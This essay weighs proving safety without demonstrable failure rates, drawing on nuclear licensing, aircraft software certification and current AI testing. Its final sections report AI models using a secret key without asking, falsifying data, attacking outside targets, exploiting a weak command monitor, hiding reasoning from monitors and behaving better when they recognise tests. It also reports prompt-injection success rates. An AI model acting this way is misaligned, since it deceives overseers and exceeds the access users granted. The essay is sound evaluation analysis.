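There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more would be about 32%, so the record fits the benchmark quite well. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, which makes five in all, but the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns there, so they were not independent. If all five had been independent, the chance of five or more would be only about 5%, and the benchmark would look too optimistic. The number of reactors that melt still matters to people who live near a plant with several.

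The count also depends on which accidents are included. Several early reactors suffered partial melting, and including them would raise the total. On the other hand, Chernobyl could be excluded because it provides little evidence about American plants. Its reactor was a Soviet design without a full containment building, which the NRC would not have licensed.

The United States alone has had one major accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, twice the benchmark rate of one in 10,000. But even if the true rate matched the benchmark, there would be a 39% chance of at least one accident by now. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200,000 reactor-years to one in 900, with the highest rate more than 200 times the lowest.

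American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another such accident. By the rule used for the 10,000 tests of the AI model, this shows only that the rate is probably below about one in 1,500 reactor-years. Confirming the benchmark from experience alone would take the country's 95 or so reactors more than 300 years of running without core damage. Confidence that reactors meet the benchmark therefore rests mainly on component tests and knowledge of physics.

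### Permission to build and permission to run

American regulators had licensed more than 50 power reactors by the time WASH-1400 appeared, though no one had fully calculated the risk of any of them. An AI developer who cannot state the probability of a disaster is in a similar position to those early applicants, who still had to show how their plants would survive the accidents on the list.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a breeder reactor, a fairly new type that makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The government's expert advisers were noncommittal about its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction anyway, on condition that the company prove the finished reactor safe before running it. Three labour unions objected, and an appeals court ruled that the Commission had to settle the question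 of safety before construction began.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It explained that the Commission had to make two findings. Before construction, the Commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. The definitive finding, about the actual reactor, could wait until the company applied to operate it. Justice William Brennan wrote that problems that seemed insuperable might be solved "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission could not consider the money already spent when it decided on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

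Justice William Douglas doubted that officials would be so strict. He wrote in dissent that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless plant.

The reactor, known as Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radioactive material escaped, and the reactor ran again from 1970 until it closed in 1972. The accident shows that a definitive finding of safety can be mistaken, though it does not show that Douglas was right about the pressure on officials.

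The two-step procedure is relevant to the worry that early checks would stop AI developers from collecting the evidence they need to pass. The Supreme Court accepted a lower standard for building a plant than for running it, which gave engineers a chance to learn. But a reactor is harmless until it is fueled, whereas developers may need to run an AI model before they have finished building it.

A 1976 California law barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated means of disposing of their most radioactive waste, a problem that nobody had yet solved. Two utilities challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, so California could not have justified the ban on safety grounds.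 But the Court accepted that the state had acted out of concern about cost, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down.

The country still had no permanent disposal site in 2025, and the ban was still in force. It did not apply to plants already under construction, such as Diablo Canyon, which went on to supply almost a tenth of the state's electricity. California's law is a conditional rule like the one Russell proposes for AI, and it has worked as a ban for almost half a century. Its supporters may regard that as a success, but the companies could not meet the condition themselves, because Congress and federal agencies were responsible for deciding on a disposal site. An AI law that depended on future scientific agreement would also set a condition that individual developers could not meet themselves.

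### Did the rules block a safer source of energy?

Critics of nuclear regulation say that it made plants so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, which killed far more people than reactors would have. In 1980 the NRC's expert advisers estimated that the pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. A large reactor produces about 8 billion a year, so replacing it with coal would cost between 8 and 160 lives annually. If a core-damage accident killed 10,000 people, a rather high figure, the reactor's expected toll at the benchmark rate would be:

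1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 death a year

This argument is strong for the 1970s and 1980s, when coal was often the alternative, but much weaker where a new reactor would compete with wind or solar power. It also depends on how much of the cost came from regulation, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Regulators added to the cost of nuclear plants by often ordering changes to ones they had already licensed, a practice known as backfitting. The chairman of an NRC task force wrote in 1985 that this had "cost consumers billions of dollars" and might in some cases have made plants less safe. Yet the commission on Three Mile Island had complained that the NRC was not systematically considering whether older plants needed improvement. These criticisms could both be true if the NRC ordered many changes without a clear idea of which ones mattered. Under a revised rule, a change beyond what is needed for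 adequate protection must bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost. The D.C. Circuit upheld that rule, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

Vernon, who writes about energy technology, argued in October 2025 that a nuclear plant is expensive partly because it is hard to run. It employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and not only because of the NRC. Its fuel needs cooling long after shutdown, and radiation rules out many ordinary materials. The best alloy for valve seats, for example, contains cobalt, and flecks of it become dangerously radioactive inside the reactor. Even so, he thinks dealing with the NRC is very costly. Operators often adopt stricter standards than the agency requires to keep it from getting involved.

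The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia support his view that regulation is only part of the problem. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. Most of the delay came after the NRC issued the licence in 2012. The builders had started work before finishing the detailed design, and the company that designed the reactors went bankrupt.

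Guerra and Khlaaf reply to the critics that the industry has a good safety record because of its rules, not because nuclear power is inherently safe. They fear that regulators are weakening those rules to supply AI data centres with electricity. But one would expect a good record whether the rules were just strict enough or much too strict, so the record does not settle the argument. In 1990 the NRC noted that a sample of plants did better than its health goals required, which "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

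Much of the dispute is about very small doses of radiation. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. They therefore ask operators to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, a principle close to ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ideas, calling them unscientific (Executive Order 14300). Guerra and Khlaaf answer that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the assumption and kept it, that no rival theory is supported by good human data at low doses, and that the "reasonably achievable" principle already takes cost into account. They are right that the evidence does not support a switch. But studies at low doses are too weak to prove the present assumption either, so regulators who keep it are choosing to be cautious.

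The same order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, even one whose design has no safety record. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July that may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation. Several smaller changes followed in the autumn. Applicants may now support a commercial licence with test data from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the War Department, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). They must explain any differences from the test reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This is a sensible way to collect evidence on a new technology if someone examines the test reactors carefully. The order also told the NRC to consult both departments about radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf, who are wary of the Energy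 Department's influence over the NRC, say that the two departments may lack the expertise and have an incentive to speed up the adoption of AI.

The NRC also aims to finish most public hearings, which used to take years, within about a year, largely by starting them before its staff complete their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) quoted the agency's chairman as saying that this "preserves public participation". The standards for a licence stay the same. The NRC's independent committee of reactor experts was noncommittal about Fermi 1 in 1956. In November the NRC narrowed the committee's work to novel designs and important safety issues, as Newsroom America reported in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

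The NRC presumes that a plant is adequately protected if it complies with the agency's regulations. The NRC can therefore lower the real standard by relaxing those regulations, even though Congress has not changed the words "adequate protection". A legislature that used the phrase for AI would leave the same power to whoever wrote the detailed rules.

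## How aircraft software is approved without a proven failure rate

Aviation regulators faced an earlier version of the problem that AI regulators face now. When computers began to take over tasks whose failure could bring down an aircraft, regulators already had a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but engineers could find no test to show whether the software met it. Regulators still require approval before use, but they now base it largely on how people specified, wrote and checked the software.

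### One in a billion

The target dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that airliners had a severe accident about once in every million flight hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Checking every hazard on Concorde against a shared total proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an airliner has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

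1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

American regulators adopted the figure in 1982 and have kept it, according to the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It applies to a single type of failure, such as losing all control of the aircraft's pitch, and not to the aircraft as a whole. It is also less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by the software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini (1993).

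Engineers can meet the target with ordinary physical parts by combining them. Suppose an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

A manufacturer can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours on a test bench within months. Multiplying such rates to estimate how often several parts will fail together assumes that the failures are independent. That assumption is the weak point, as it is in a nuclear plant's fault trees, so the FAA does not rely on multiplication alone. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and it treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A low calculated failure rate is also not enough if experience shows that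 the failure can happen.

The FAA already leaves some risks out of the calculation because nobody can quantify them. It does not consider it feasible to estimate how often pilots and mechanics make mistakes, so manufacturers must show instead that the crew would notice a failure and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. Evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate their probability, so for some escape equipment the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests.

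Software was a much bigger gap. A pump wears out, but a mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur together. Engineers can't add a safety margin to software as they can to a physical part by using thicker metal. They also can't assume that a program that works under extreme conditions will work under milder ones, as they do with cars.

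### Three billion hours

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run the software and count the failures. Suppose the program has the same small chance *p* of failing in each hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the engineers need a run so long that a program with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

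(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The earlier figures for the biology model and American reactors come from this rule. For a rate of one in a billion, *n* must be three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one computer. A thousand computers running side by side would need 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers corrected the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have a new program and would have to start testing again.

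In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way round this problem. One option was to track how a program improves as programmers remove its faults, then project the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the rest appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

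The limit is less severe for programs that receive few inputs. Flight-control software typically handles ten or more a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a day and engineers could test ten a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years instead of more than a million. Faster computers can also simulate far more flying than was possible in 1993, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks each answer. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that doubts about both would come to matter more than the length of the test.

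### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If three hydraulic systems are safer than one, three programs might be too. Separate teams could write them from the same specification, and the aircraft would use the output that most of them agreed on. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could feasibly test each program separately and calculate this figure from the results.

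The calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. If they don't, the same three programs could, in the worst case, fail together about once in 100 hours. The engineers would therefore have to measure how often the programs fail together, and since that rate must be extremely low, measuring it would require the original test.

A long test can also mislead engineers. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. In 100 years of testing, the engineers would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs failed independently and the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

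Programmers do make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, published an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is likely to fail on it too. Using several versions still improved reliability in such experiments, and Airbus uses different programs in its flight-control computers. But nobody can say how much the method improves a system that is already very reliable.

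### Evidence about the work

The industry's main standard for aircraft software, DO-178, sets no failure rate. An earlier version, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993, states that the methods examined for estimating the probability of remaining errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. The current version, DO-178C (2011), repeats the point in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), manufacturers may propose another method, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in full.

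The manufacturer begins with the aircraft and works out how severe each possible failure would be. That severity determines the software's development assurance level, which sets how much work the developers have to do. The severity also determines the limit for failures of physical parts.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for physical failures, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
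|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: distress to passengers, much harder work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation needed | 26 | No set amount of code |

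Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to the requirements. At Level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

The last column of the table concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose an aircraft should allow reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. For Level B, two tests of this decision could be enough, one in which the computer allows reverse thrust and one in which it does not. If both tests have the left wheels on the ground and the right wheels in the air, the program passes even if its author forgot the right-hand sensor. For Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. That takes at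 least four tests here, and one of them would expose the mistake.

If the tests never reach some part of the code, the developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose. But even tests that reach all the code do not show that the requirements were right.

### Does careful work make reliable software?

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that officials demanded a very low failure rate and, since nobody could prove it, settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification". They accepted that good practice makes errors less likely, but objected that nobody had measured by how much, so no one could get from a list of completed tasks to a failure rate of one in a billion. Even a perfect record with a method proves little. If ten earlier projects using it all succeeded, someone with no other information should give the next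 about an 8% chance of failure.

Regulators knew about the gap. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with fully digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, quotes the British regulator's head of avionics as admitting that the regulator could not fully verify that the A320's software was free of errors.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that people were using their argument to defend the standard, saying the authorities had been right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion because nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini thought society had more honest options. It could refuse to use such systems, use them while admitting that confidence in them was limited, or openly accept a higher risk at first as a political decision. Another option is to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software.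 In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators would not credit safety-critical software with a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safeguard.

The 2011 article also suggests that careful work is better understood as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, since reviews and tests are meant to remove them all, and a program with no faults never fails. For the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the one-in-a-billion target allows about a 10% chance of one failure in 30 years. If the engineers could justify 90% confidence that the software has no fault capable of causing that failure, the chance would also be at most 10%, which makes the target look much less remote. But justifying even 90% confidence requires evidence about how often careful work leaves a dangerous fault behind, and the industry has not collected it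 systematically.

Defenders of the standard point to the safety record. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because experience in service has shown that they result in an acceptable level of safety. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in 25,000 departures in 1959 and about one in 29 million in recent years, and credits regulation for much of the improvement.

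The record is good evidence that the whole system works, including better engines, weather radar, pilot training and the investigation of every crash. It is weaker evidence about the software. If an aircraft type flew 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, which is more than most types ever fly, the 3/*n* rule would only put the failure rate below one in 100 million per hour. There have also been near misses, as in October 2008, when the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 misread bursts of false data from one of its sensor units and twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The record does rule out the possibility that the standard lets through large numbers of dangerous faults, because airliners would have crashed because of them.

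### The 737 MAX

All this work depends on classifying the failure correctly at the start. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, but this rule does not apply to major failures. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

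In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but did not raise the system's classification. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The pilots faced a shaking control column and several confusing warnings at once. Boeing had left these out when it tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in an early simulation and called the result catastrophic.

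MCAS worked as specified. Developers who follow DO-178C check a program against its requirements, and here the requirements were wrong. A mathematical proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented the crashes either.

The FAA was badly placed to notice the problem because it had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. American law lets the agency delegate such checks to a manufacturer's own employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the 2016 change. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. At one crash per billion flight hours, fewer than one would be expected among several thousand aircraft flying for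 decades. Despite the analysts' estimate, the agency let the MAX keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress tightened certification in 2020, and in 2024 the FAA issued guidance telling manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond. An AI law that set stricter duties for more dangerous models would risk a similar misclassification if developers rated their own models, though the crashes do not show that evidence about process is useless.

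### Software that nobody wrote

DO-178C fits machine learning badly because it was written for software that people design. An airliner might one day use a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The program that runs the network is short and consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition. A single photograph could make nearly every line run, so engineers would reach almost full statement coverage while learning almost nothing. The network's behaviour comes from its trained parameters, which nobody can trace to a requirement.

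The industry accepts this diagnosis. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, first studied why engineers could not rely on existing standards for AI, and published the results as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It is now writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will work, control the quality of the training data and measure performance against set thresholds.

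The draft also excludes anything above Level C, so a manufacturer could not use it to certify a network whose failure might kill people. SAE International and EUROCAE say the cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. Level C is also roughly the highest level at which testing can still demonstrate the required failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate of one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 units could complete in about four months. The test conditions would still have to resemble real flying, which is difficult to show for a camera system that will operate in every kind of weather.

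Progress has been slow. The committee started work in 2019, and the first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it needs to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build these specifications into the rules for particular parts of the industry. In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on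 advanced automation, where there may be no human operator present.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The agency would vary the evidence required according to how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. If people act on its output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation using the tool would have to show that it is good enough for the risk.

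## What can be shown about the safety of AI systems today

A popular chatbot may have a billion conversations in a day, while most aircraft types never fly 300 million hours. AI developers therefore have far more behaviour to count than aircraft makers do, and these counts support some useful claims about safety. Other claims require a mathematical proof or an explanation of what happens inside the network, and today developers can provide these for only a small part of what a regulator would like to know.

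### A million clean conversations

Suppose a developer draws a million conversations at random from real use, checks each one and finds no serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule from aircraft software, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in similar use is below 3 in a million. But at a billion conversations a day, the result still allows:

1,000,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 3,000 failures a day

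That limit would be excellent if the failures were wrong cooking times, but dreadful if they were help with building weapons. To lower it to one failure a day, the developer would have to check three billion conversations without missing a failure, and find none. If an automated checker detects only half of all failures, a million clean results show only that the failure rate is below 6 in a million.

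OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of this general kind, which the company ran before releasing the model in September 2026. Researchers took 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. They replayed each conversation up to the last step and let the new model continue, while another model imitated the tools. An automated monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Grade 4 is for actions that belong to a broader plan at odds with what the developers want.

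GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and none at grade 4. In one flagged case, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model found a service's secret key and used it, without asking, to read messages on Slack. The true rate of grade 3 flags on such tasks probably lies between about one in 2,300 and one in 1,100. The lack of grade 4 flags shows only that their rate is below about one in 18,000, which would still allow 55 a day if the model carried out a million tasks a day.

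The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 grade 3 flags on the same tasks, so the test is fairly good evidence that the new model behaves better on this kind of work. But the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information there than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to the monitor detecting less misbehavior.

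### When conditions change

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled, and small changes in those conditions can greatly change the failure rate. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about one in 590. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified nothing. A tester who saw only those 20,000 runs would have put the rate below one in 6,700. That limit would have been correct for those instructions, but the rate under the first instructions was more than ten times higher.

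The UK AI Security Institute found a bigger difference. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. If a certificate gave the lower rate, a customer who left one sentence out of the instructions could face a rate 30 times higher.

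Developers also change the product. In October 2026 SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that this variant rarely refused to help with evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. The testing exposed a weakness before release and led to a repair. But the early and updated variants had the same underlying model and gave nearly opposite results, so a regulator would need to know which configuration the testers had used, and test again when it changed. Giving an agent a new tool, such as access to a bank account, changes the conditions too.

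### Attackers choose the sample

Random sampling does not work against people who search for failures. One common attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 0.21%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability:

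1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.88

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets may resist every attack and a good attacker learns from each failure. Gray Swan, a security company, therefore measured repeated attempts directly, using 1,810 attacks that people had devised in the first months of 2026. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

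Tests against known attacks are useful for measuring how well a model withstands those attacks. But nobody can take a random sample of attacks that people have yet to invent, so the results cannot be used to put an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This is true of an engine, but a language model can often detect that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it recognized a test of its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in tests than in use.

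A year later, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that document, concluded that future versions will always be aware of evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That forecast is based on a short trend, but the trend is making tests harder to rely on.

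OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. A small experiment with two Anthropic models suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave them a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

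A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can fail less often in testing than in use. If recognition were random, testers could correct for this. For a model that recognised half of all tests, they would double the measured failure rate. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a good test of honesty gives the model an unusual opportunity to be dishonest, which makes the situation look contrived. If the model recognises every test of this kind, the results put no upper limit on how often it will be dishonest when the opportunity is real.

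OpenAI tried to allow for this in its Codex test by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned that it might be in a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method would miss any case in which a model suspected a test without saying so. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

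### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. For example, testers can try a number-sorting program on thousands of lists. To prove the program correct, an engineer first writes a formal specification that requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. The engineer then shows, one logical step at a time, that the program meets this specification for every possible list.

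A proof checker is a small program that examines each step of a machine-checked proof and rejects any that does not follow from the earlier ones. It applies the same test however careful the proof's author is, and even if the author is an AI model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid step they make up.

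*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the method's reputation to two results from 2005. Georges Gonthier completed a checked proof, about 60,000 lines long, that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same one. The developers of CompCert, a compiler, proved that it preserves the meaning of human-written code when translating it into processor instructions.

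CompCert's proof has held up in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested several compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. About six years of processor time testing CompCert revealed no case where the proved part produced wrong code. By contrast, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that had proofs. The proofs were valid, but they relied on wrong assumptions about other software, or on faulty specifications and tools.

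A specification can be wrong. If the one for the sorting program doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it, because an empty list is never out of order. The Boeing 737 MAX's software also met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be writing the right specification.

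### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, few companies could afford to formally verify software. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code that controls what every other program may do with the computer's memory and devices. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, one expert verifies about 435 lines of code a year.

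In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the effort spent on seL4. A company that said in 2024 it could not afford to verify its software may have been right, but the same claim would be much less convincing now.

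The comparison slightly overstates the new proofs, because they cover less. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires. One of the new proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that these programs, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common and dangerous type of fault, but not for larger inputs or for programs that run several tasks at once. The library could also still return a wrong answer.

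All these proofs concern code that people or models wrote. An engineer could also prove that the program running a neural network does its arithmetic correctly, but that proof would apply equally to a helpful model and a harmful one, because they differ only in their trained parameters.

Engineers can still make AI much safer by verifying the software around the network. They can prove that a program which isolates an AI agent will never let it write to files outside its own folder, or that a payment system will refuse any transfer above £1,000 without a human's approval. These guarantees hold whatever the network does, so nobody has to understand the network. They don't cover a human who approves transfers without reading them, or an administrator who sets up the system wrongly. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model was supposed to block dangerous commands, but the testers had deliberately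 configured it badly. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the gaps in 0.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the effects an AI system has on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell, Bengio and colleagues describe a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that, if the world model is right, what the AI proposes will meet the specification, or at least that the chance of breaking it is below some limit.

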